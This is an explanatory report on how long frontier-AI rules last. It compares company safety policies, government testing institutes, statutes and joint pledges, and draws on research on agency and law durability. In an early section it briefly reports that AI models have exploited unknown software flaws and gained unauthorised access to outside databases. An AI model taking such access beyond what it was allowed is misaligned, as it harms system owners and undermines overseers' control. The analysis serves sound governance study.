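# How long company commitments, standards bodies and laws on frontier AI last

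## Who makes rules for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Only a few companies can afford to build them. The rules for those companies come from their own promises, from technical institutes and standards bodies that test models or write norms, and from statutes.

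### Frontier models and why they have rules of their own

A model that was at the frontier in 2023 would not be there today, so a law cannot simply list the models it covers. Legislators instead set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model (its "training compute"), the developer's revenue, or both. Training compute roughly indicates a model's capability before anyone has tested it, and a revenue threshold exempts small firms. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, suggests adding research spending as a criterion, to cover the leading developers without shutting out newcomers.

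Much of the harm that people fear from AI is already illegal. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford gives the example of a political consultant who cloned President Biden's voice for phone calls meant to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The Federal Communications Commission used a 1991 telephone statute to fine the consultant $6 million and the company that carried the calls $1 million.

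The case for special rules is that a fine comes after the damage. The dangers developers consider gravest are help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that act on their own in harmful ways. Thomas argues that some of this harm would be irreversible and too large to compensate, so a later lawsuit would be almost useless and checks are needed before release. Wildeford makes the same point by noting that Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but a society can learn this way only from disasters it survives.

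AI models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that write rules too early may entrench a policy that does not work, while waiting too long leaves people exposed.

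Many different bodies write the rules for frontier AI because there are reasons both for and against leaving the job to developers. Developers know far more about their models than any government does. But they also compete, and one that spends longer on safety releases its model later and may lose customers and investors. Arrangements differ in how they balance developers' knowledge against this competitive pressure.

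### A company policy, a testing institute and a statute

A company safety policy is a developer's published statement of what it will test its models for and which safeguards it will apply as they grow more capable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a leading example. Anthropic can change the policy itself, and in early 2026 it dropped a guarantee about new model releases because, as Thomas recounts, competitors were pressing ahead. The company also does most of the checking, since outsiders see only what it publishes or chooses to show them. Wildeford observes that companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments whenever they like, with few immediate consequences. The main penalty for a breach is embarrassment, which is effective only while governments and the public are watching.

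Companies sometimes sign joint pledges, often at a government's request. The newest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the accord is voluntary and commits the leaders of six technology companies to controls and audits for frontier models. A joint pledge makes companies easier to compare, but each signatory still decides whether to comply.

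A testing institute is a government body that evaluates AI models, usually without the power to compel a developer to take part. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's tasks as signing voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating capabilities that could threaten national security, and helping industry develop voluntary standards. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

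The Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. It took its present name in autumn 2026, after the president told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms mean the same thing in federal usage. Other governments also have institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute, whose *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of an international network.

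The institute and each developer agree on the terms of testing, but the executive branch can redirect the institute without asking Congress. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST acknowledged that the institute had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives. Two former government officials said that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). The institute does its own testing, so it relies less on a developer's word than the reader of a company policy does. But it cannot impose penalties, and a developer that ends its agreement or ignores the test results does not break the law by doing so.

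A technical standard is an agreed written specification that might set out how to run a particular test or which records a developer should keep. Private organisations usually write and revise standards through committees on which companies are well represented. NIST contributes some early drafts. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a group that writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that then go into the private process. Nobody has to follow a standard or faces a legal penalty for breaching it until a law, a contract or a regulator relies on it.

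In an audit, an outside examiner checks whether a developer's conduct and records comply with a standard, a law or the developer's own policy. An evaluation instead measures what a model can do. A developer could pass an audit with a dangerous model if the rules it was audited against allowed one.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds the people and companies it covers until the legislature changes or repeals it, a court strikes it down, or a higher law displaces it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the current American model. According to *United States*, Tam's overview of the emerging rules, large developers have had to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. California's legislature can amend the act, and Congress could preempt it, meaning override it with federal law. State bodies check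 compliance, and the act as enacted in 2025 lets California's attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The European Union has the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Congress has passed no equivalent law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier bills in early December, all still proposals.

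An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Unlike a statute, it needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it without one. According to Arnold & Porter, the "super intelligence" order changes no statute, places no duty on private companies and contains no penalty.

Presidents can act more forcefully by using powers that older statutes already give them. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The restriction had legal force, but informal negotiations ended it within weeks. This fits the view of two legal scholars whom the paper cites, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, that such "presidential regulation" is less stable than a statute.

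### How the arrangements depend on one another

Few rules stay in the arrangement where they began. Wildeford describes a common path in which one company writes an internal policy, other companies and governments take up the idea in a joint pledge, and the workable parts become industry best practice. If too few firms follow the practice, or if it falls short, a legislature can turn it into law. Airlines, for example, adopted safety practices through their associations, and federal rules later built on them. Aviation had decades to do this, but Wildeford doubts that there will be as much time for AI.

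California's act gives legal force to a company's own policy. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers call the approach "trust but verify": developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. Under the act as passed, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework is liable to a penalty. But the company still decides what to promise, and it can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less.

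A regulator can also accept a standard as proof of compliance, as the EU's AI Act allows. Where an official European standard covers one of the Act's requirements, a developer that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet that requirement. The private bodies that write these standards consist mostly of industry participants, as Thomas points out, so companies help decide what even a demanding statute means in practice.

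Courts can also set standards for AI companies. In a negligence suit, a judge or jury decides whether a company took reasonable care, and Wildeford explains that the usual practice of similar companies helps them decide. A court may therefore use a promise that nobody can enforce directly to judge whether a company was careless. The law firm Arnold & Porter predicts that voluntary commitments like those in the White House accord could eventually shape expectations even for companies that never signed, but a court would have to adopt this view.

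Companies may end up hiring auditors both to keep a promise and to comply with the law. The accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), while Illinois will require audits by law. The auditor's work could be much the same in both cases, but skipping the audit would be illegal only under the Illinois requirement.

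Some writers want to merge the arrangements in a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that makes and enforces rules for its members. For AI, this is still a proposal. In Thomas's version, Congress would make membership compulsory and a government agency would have to approve the rules. The model is FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put forward a similar idea in the summer of 2026.

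### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

The exact days for the American institute come from a chronology by the EA Crux Project, a secondary source.

- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI and announces the U.S. AI Safety Institute.
- August 1, 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
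- August 29, 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements with the American institute.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- June 3, 2025: The Trump administration renames the institute CAISI.
- January 2026: California's frontier AI act takes effect.
- February 2026: Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect.
- September 29, 2026: Leaders of six technology companies sign the White House accord.
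- December 3, 2026: The accord's signatories and the administration set dates for audits and controls.

### Four questions for comparing them

Durability is how likely a rule is to keep its content and its effect on conduct when incentives, governments or technology change. Enforcement is the ability of someone other than the rule-breaker to detect a breach and impose consequences for it. Legitimacy is whether those who write a rule have the right to set it, judged by who authorized them and whether the people affected have a say. Market effects are a rule's effects on developers' costs, competition among developers and the chances of a new company entering the field.

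## What it means for a rule to last

A rule can keep its name and remain on the books long after it has stopped affecting what people do. Durability covers both a rule's content and its effect on conduct, so a claim that a rule has lasted needs a starting date, what the rule required on that date, and a period to check. The claim that California's law is durable is too vague to test. A testable version is that large developers will still publish safety frameworks in 2031, and will do so because the law requires it.

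### Three senses of survival

A rule survives formally if the document, body or law still exists, even under a new name. It survives substantively if it still contains the obligations that mattered at the start. Continued compliance means the people or companies it covers still do what it requires.

An agency's formal survival can differ from the survival of its work. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) describes how Republicans in Congress targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department in 1995. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service ceased to exist as an independent agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the third target, the United States Geological Survey, which survived. A count of agencies would show two terminations, although much of the National Biological Service's work continued. Greasley and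 Hanretty (2016) likewise distinguish between ending an agency and ending a policy.

A rule can remain on the books without being followed. The Fifteenth Amendment has barred American states from denying the vote on grounds of race since 1870, yet for generations southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. A company may also keep running a safety test after the rule requiring it has lapsed, because customers expect the test. Compliance alone is therefore weak evidence that a rule works, since a developer might have run the test without the rule.

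Three AI cases are hard to classify without these distinctions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy formally survived its 2026 rewrite but lost its guarantee about new releases. The American testing institute has formally survived under two new names, but whether it has survived in substance depends on how much of its original work remains in its new mission. The EU's AI Act is in force and still contains the duties that legislators have postponed, but nobody can observe compliance with them until they apply.

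### Durable, rigid and adaptable rules

A rule is rigid if its text is hard to change. A rule is adaptable if its makers can update the details as circumstances change while keeping its purpose. Durability is different from both, and a rigid rule may not last.

Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less, dangerous models will fall outside the law even though its text hasn't changed. Letting a regulator change the threshold would make the law less rigid and probably more durable, but the regulator might also raise the threshold until the law covered nobody.

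An observer has to judge each amendment by what it does to the original obligations. A duty to test survives when a better test replaces an outdated one, but not when the test becomes optional. Amendments are harder to judge when a company replaces a precise promise with a broader one and calls the change an improvement. Observers can best avoid being misled by writing down the original obligations before anyone proposes to change them.

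### Why some rules persist

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) examines what happened to American reforms after they passed, in areas such as farm subsidies, taxes and emissions trading. Patashnik argues that the reforms that last destroy the existing "policy subsystem", roughly the agencies, legislators and interest groups that used to run an area, and change the politics around it. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) explains that the book concerns reforms that serve the general public without the backing of powerful interest groups. Rules for frontier AI fit this description quite well, because they protect large numbers of mostly unorganised people by restricting a few rich companies.

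Airline deregulation is one of Patashnik's cases. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out federal control of fares and routes, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had exercised that control, closed in 1985. Deregulation lasted partly because anyone who wanted the old system back would have had to build a new regulator.

A statute's most obvious protection is the legal procedure for repealing it. Congress must pass another statute, which takes majorities in the House and Senate, usually 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Political scientists call each place where someone can block a change a veto point. Executive orders and company safety policies lack this protection. Veto points also make a statute harder to improve.

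Opponents of a law also have to win back the public's attention. Washington Monthly's *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) explains that laws often pass when activists and the media draw politicians' attention to a new problem. Once a law is in place, much of the public accepts it as a fact of life, and groups that benefit from it organise to defend it.

Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, is an example of a rule with such defenders. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Johnson was confident older Americans would mobilise to protect their new benefits, and that the program became a great political success. But beneficiaries do not always defend a law. According to Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement*, Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act a year after passing it. The law expanded older people's benefits but also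 charged them for the expansion, and many of them protested. Defenders are even harder to find for a rule on frontier AI, because people rarely notice a disaster that did not happen. Its most active supporters may be the auditors and safety staff whose jobs depend on it.

An agency that relies on a yearly budget needs fresh approval every year, so opponents can cut its funding without repealing anything. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington research group, the political scientist Stuart Kasdin discussed his finding that programs survive more easily when Congress runs them through the tax code or as entitlements, which pay everyone who qualifies. Testing AI models takes specialist staff and computing power, so a testing institute is more exposed to budget cuts than a simple duty to publish a document, though enforcing that duty also costs money.

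Companies that have already paid to comply may also be less interested in repeal. A developer cannot recover what it spent on an incident-reporting system, and it may prefer a rule that makes its rivals bear the same cost. This argument is weaker where most of the cost recurs. If every new model needs months of testing, repeal would still save the developer money on the next one. Governments face a similar calculation with their own agencies. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argue that politicians hesitate to close an agency because they cannot reverse the decision and a replacement is expensive.

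Finally, a government can hand a decision to a body that it cannot easily control. The reasoning comes from the literature on credible commitment, in which a commitment is credible if others believe its maker will keep it even when tempted to break it. One way to make a commitment credible is to give up the power to break it, as governments do when they let an independent central bank set interest rates. Lewis describes two versions of this idea for public agencies. In one, politicians who expect to lose office design an agency that their successors cannot easily control. In the other, they limit their own control so that others will trust the arrangement.

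Both versions depend on the agency continuing to exist. Insulation from day-to-day control provides little protection if a new government can close the agency. Lewis suggests that detailed statutes, administrative procedures or budget rules may be stronger commitments. Successful insulation also has a drawback. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, warns that if the agencies that persist are also the ones least open to presidential direction, presidents may lose the ability to manage the executive branch.

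### How often agencies end

In a 2002 study, Lewis tested the common belief that government agencies live forever. He used the United States Government Manual to list agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory, educational and research bodies. Of the 426 agencies, 251 no longer existed at the end of 1997. The paper gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

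Herbert Kaufman's earlier study had made agencies look far safer, because it found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies. Lewis objects that Kaufman included only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any created and abolished in between. The same mistake is easy to make with AI rules, because a list of the policies in force today leaves out the ones that have disappeared.

Lewis's data contain 6,550 agency-years, one for each calendar year in which he observed an agency. Dividing the 251 endings by that total gives a crude average risk of about 3.8% a year. He then estimated how different conditions changed the risk for agencies that were still alive:

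- Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.
- A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the risk by about 67%.
- The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency.
- A switch from full control by one party to full control by the other raised it by 236%.
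- In wartime, when presidents reorganise the government, the risk was about two and a half times as high.

These results support the argument about veto points more than the idea that a secure place in the budget protects an agency. Whether an agency had its own budget line, which Lewis used as a measure of size, made little difference to its survival.

Lewis counted an agency as terminated only if it lost all its functions or if its name, location and functions all changed. An agency that only changed its name, or moved whole into a larger agency, counted as surviving. By this definition, an institute with a new name and a new mission would also survive if it stayed in the same place. His measure is therefore close to formal survival, and he notes that the death rate could be higher if it included agencies whose missions had changed fundamentally.

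### How often legislatures change their minds

Estimates of how long laws last depend even more on what researchers count. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa followed landmark federal laws enacted from 1951 to 2006 and recorded when Congress repealed any part of them. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, he reports that the risk of such a repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes and then falls. The risk is about 25% lower under divided government and about 20% lower if the party that passed the law still has a majority in at least one chamber.

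Ragusa counts a law as repealed if it loses a single provision, so long laws look fragile. Before the 2010 midterm elections, he estimated that the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, had a 52% to 69% chance of losing at least one provision during a two-year Congress, depending on who won. He attributed the high figures largely to the law's size, which he guessed was 1,300 provisions. The act survived more than fifty repeal votes in Congress between 2013 and 2016, according to *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, a later article by Ragusa and Nate Birkhead.

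That article counts only major repeals and finds 89 between 1877 and 2012, roughly two every three years, though they came in bursts. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), a summary of the research, reports that repeals are most likely when a united party returns to power after a long time in the minority. Tax laws and wartime laws were especially vulnerable.

Researchers disagree about whether a law lasts longer if rival parties pass it together. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government are more durable, though the difference appears only over a long enough period. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable, and argue that a strong, unified coalition can entrench what it wants. Part of the explanation may be that Maltzman and Shipan studied amendments,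 including those that strengthen a law, while Ragusa studied repealed provisions. A law that Congress improves every few years would look less durable in Maltzman and Shipan's study but could look durable in Ragusa's.

None of these figures shows what would have happened if the law had never passed. Zach Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter?* estimates this using more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Winning and losing proposals within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold are probably similar in other respects, so later differences between them are mostly due to the result of the vote. After 100 years, just under 80% of the approved policies were in place, compared with just under 40% of the rejected ones. Passing a policy therefore raised its chance of being in place a century later by about 40 percentage points.

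Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies create their own support over time, which counts against the idea that rules last because their beneficiaries defend them. He thinks policies persist because people stop paying attention after the vote, and he found less persistence where interest was likely to grow. The two explanations may apply to different kinds of policy. Medicare pays benefits to an identifiable group of voters, which gives them a reason to organise, whereas many state laws give nobody a comparable reason.

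### Why these rates transfer only loosely to AI

The studies cover American agencies, statutes and referendums, but not company safety policies or joint pledges, which have fewer outside obstacles to change. Freitas-Groff guesses that corporate policies are less persistent than public ones, but he is very uncertain and knows of no comparable estimates. Even a government testing institute may fall outside Lewis's data, since he excluded research bodies and offices too small to be listed in the Government Manual.

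AI is also getting more attention, which removes the main protection that Freitas-Groff identified. That attention could make the rules stronger or weaker, but politicians are unlikely to forget the subject. AI also changes much faster than most of the things that older laws regulate. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies survive politically for so long that technological change may be the more common reason they stop mattering. For frontier AI, this could happen within a few years, as new training methods or uses make an old threshold or test irrelevant.

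The older studies still help rule out the extreme assumptions that an agency will last merely because it exists or that a statute will fall merely because its opponents win an election. Lewis's finding that statutes protect agencies is also a reason to expect rules based in legislation to outlast those a president can withdraw alone. But using his 3.8% in a forecast for an AI policy would make the forecast look more precise than it is.

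### What a yearly risk adds up to

Suppose a rule has the same chance *p* every year of being repealed or emptied of its content. Its chance of lasting *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As an illustration, not an estimate for any real rule, a 5% yearly risk gives a 77% chance of lasting five years (0.95⁵), and a 20% yearly risk gives a 33% chance (0.8⁵). The chance that the rule is still in force falls to one half after about 13.5 years at 5% and about three years at 20%.

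In practice, the risk that a law or agency will end changes over time. Ragusa's results suggest that a new federal law becomes more vulnerable during its first decade, and Lewis's suggest that the risk to an agency rises sharply when its opponents take power. A rule that faces little risk in quiet years could therefore still face a large one after an election.

The oldest arrangement considered here, the White House commitments of July 2023, was less than three and a half years old in December 2026. California's frontier law had been in effect for less than a year. Surviving for so short a time is very weak evidence that a rule is durable. In the example above, the rule with a 5% yearly risk has an 84% chance of lasting three and a half years, and the rule with a 20% risk has a 46% chance. Even a rule with a 50% yearly risk has about a 9% chance.

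Adding more rules to the sample helps less than it seems to. A single act of Congress could preempt several state laws at once, so ten state laws are not ten independent observations. The period also includes only one change of president, in January 2025, although Lewis found that political turnover is one of the main causes of agency deaths. Most of the laws are also still younger than the age at which repeal becomes most likely in Ragusa's data.

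## Pledges that several companies sign together

Governments organize most joint pledges on AI because they can collect signatures much faster than they can pass a law. The Biden White House obtained the first major set in 2023, and Britain and South Korea obtained another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In autumn 2026, President Trump and President Macron of France each announced one, less than six weeks apart.

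The organizer of a joint pledge wants as many well-known companies as possible to sign, which makes vague wording attractive. Some companies train models, while others sell chips or build products on models made by others. A promise precise enough to change what one of them does might be irrelevant to another. In 2023, companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what that would involve, so they could sign with different work in mind. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the phrase could mean removing abusive images or watching how young children use chatbots.

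Signing brings a company good publicity and an answer to critics who want regulation. It may also give the company influence over later rules. Signatories of Trump's accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, the accord's steps might become law. Each signatory also gets its rivals' promise to take on similar burdens, but that promise is worth little if the signatory can't check whether they keep it.

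Leaving a pledge has few consequences because a company can stop doing what it promised without announcing it. A regulator might treat the broken promise as deceiving the public, but none of the four pledges has a penalty of its own. Staying on the list also demands little of a company. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but as Wang and colleagues note, nobody undid the 2023 commitments, which still stand, at least formally.

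### The 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- test models for dangerous behaviour before release, using both staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights;
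- reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what models can and cannot do;
- research risks to society;
- apply AI to major social problems.

Wang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text. For each of the 16 companies, they collected what the company itself had published up to December 31, 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. A company scored one point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the researchers didn't find enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

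The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect the July signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments.

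Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper reports an average score of 17% in its abstract but 23% in its results section, because it gives Palantir zero in one part and 100% in another. The commitment ranks last with either figure, and at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

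Some of the high scores overstate what the companies did. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, but half of them made no models that produce sound or images and got most of their points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum for sharing information because they all belonged to a consortium run by the American testing institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

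A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about how it protects its model weights. The scoring method can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

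The study also has no comparison group of similar companies that did not sign. For example, all 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but a company that wants customers would probably do that without a pledge. The 53% therefore measures documented conduct, not how much the commitments changed it. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

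### Seoul and the promise to publish a policy

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including the main American developers and firms from South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. They all promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company would say in its framework the point at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that point.

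This pledge required companies to publish a framework by a set date, so anyone could check whether they had. Several companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived. Later that year METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined the pledge afterwards. The count did not include the remaining six original signatories: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

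Once a framework existed, compliance became harder to judge. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without detailed safety information. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The companies had promised transparency in Seoul, but the text set no deadline for publishing test results, and nobody was responsible for ruling on compliance.

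### The White House Accord of September 2026

The accord that Trump announced on September 29, 2026 is one page long and narrower than the 2023 commitments. Six executives signed it: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, those who attended the meeting but did not sign included Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos.

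The signatories promised four layers of control. On December 3, they and the administration set dates for these layers, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

| Layer | Promise in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
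| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the team and the auditor | "Aim to" hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the law firm Baker Botts finds no formal enforcement mechanism in it (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Those at the signing disagreed about how much it settled. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

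The December dates improve the accord, but some of its pledges remain hard to check. Outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will have more trouble judging its minimum standards, because the signatories are to develop those standards themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so one company could commission months of work and another a brief review, and both would meet the deadline. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the accord's four layers includes publishing them. Companies promised only to aim for a committee meeting by January 31, so one that misses that date will not have broken its pledge.

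The regular meetings also carry a legal risk. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that competitors who set standards together may face antitrust complaints, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over alleged coordination to slow development. Lawyers worried about such suits may prefer general language, which would make the standards harder for outsiders to check.

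### The Paris call of November 2026

On November 9, 2026, France organised a broader pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the signatories, based on a Canadian government statement. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations also signed.

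According to BetaKit, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. xAI and Nvidia are not on the Canadian list, so OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both autumn pledges. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but are not on the Canadian list, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an endorser. The call is still open to new signatories.

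Developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and set up ways to shut those models down. The signatories also agreed to put non-sensitive test results into a public repository in a standard format, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). This goes further than the White House Accord because it would let outsiders compare developers' results. Governments also made promises, including safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale damage.

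France's announcement contains no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. A repository could put some pressure on the companies, since a missing result would be easy to notice, but nobody has promised to build one by any particular date.

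### What happened with Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried a similar arrangement decades earlier, long enough ago for researchers to study its effects. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers then launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade body, adopted it in 1988 and required all members to take part. Members agreed to follow guiding principles and codes of practice covering areas such as pollution prevention and plant safety, and they reported their own progress.

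King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether membership made companies cleaner. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which American plants report the chemicals they release, and weighted the releases by toxicity. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry, and followed members and non-members from 1987 to 1996.

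Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found some evidence that they improved more slowly. They attribute this to opportunism, because without penalties a company can benefit from the programme's good name while leaving the work to others. Chemical releases were falling across the industry in those years, so without a comparison with non-members, a member's real progress could be wrongly credited to the pledge.

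*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found, however, that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants between 1988 and 2001. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own property, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. AI developers may likewise keep promises that protect their own business, such as guarding trade secrets, more reliably than those that mainly protect other people.

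From the mid-2000s, the trade body, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems, instead of letting them grade themselves as the original programme had. As with an audit of an AI developer, a company could still pass while doing more harm than its rivals, because the auditors certify its management system and not its emissions.

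### Do dated, checkable promises last longer?

The argument for precise promises is that a deadline makes failure visible, and companies will keep their word to avoid the embarrassment. The Seoul pledge supports the part about deadlines, since companies that had published nothing for months produced frameworks as the summit approached. But the six original signatories missing from METR's count could apparently tolerate the embarrassment, and nothing in the pledge increased it over time.

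In the 2023 scores, companies averaged 34% on rewarding people who report flaws, a fairly concrete promise, and 55% on researching risks to society, a commitment that includes the vague promises about privacy and children. This gap may not be evidence against precise wording. Wang and colleagues accepted minimal evidence where the wording was unclear, which made vague promises easier to pass, so the lower score may only mean that failure was easier to see.

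Vague promises will probably stay formally in force longer than precise ones. A company that finds a precise promise inconvenient has to break it openly or rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its guarantee about new releases, but it can keep a promise to "advance AI safety research" almost indefinitely while doing very little.

Companies seem more likely to keep following precise promises, but a single deadline is not enough. A company that signed the White House Accord could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, 2026, then end the contract in March without missing another. If the company instead had to publish the results of an annual audit, outsiders could check each year whether it had stopped.

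## Safety policies that companies write for themselves

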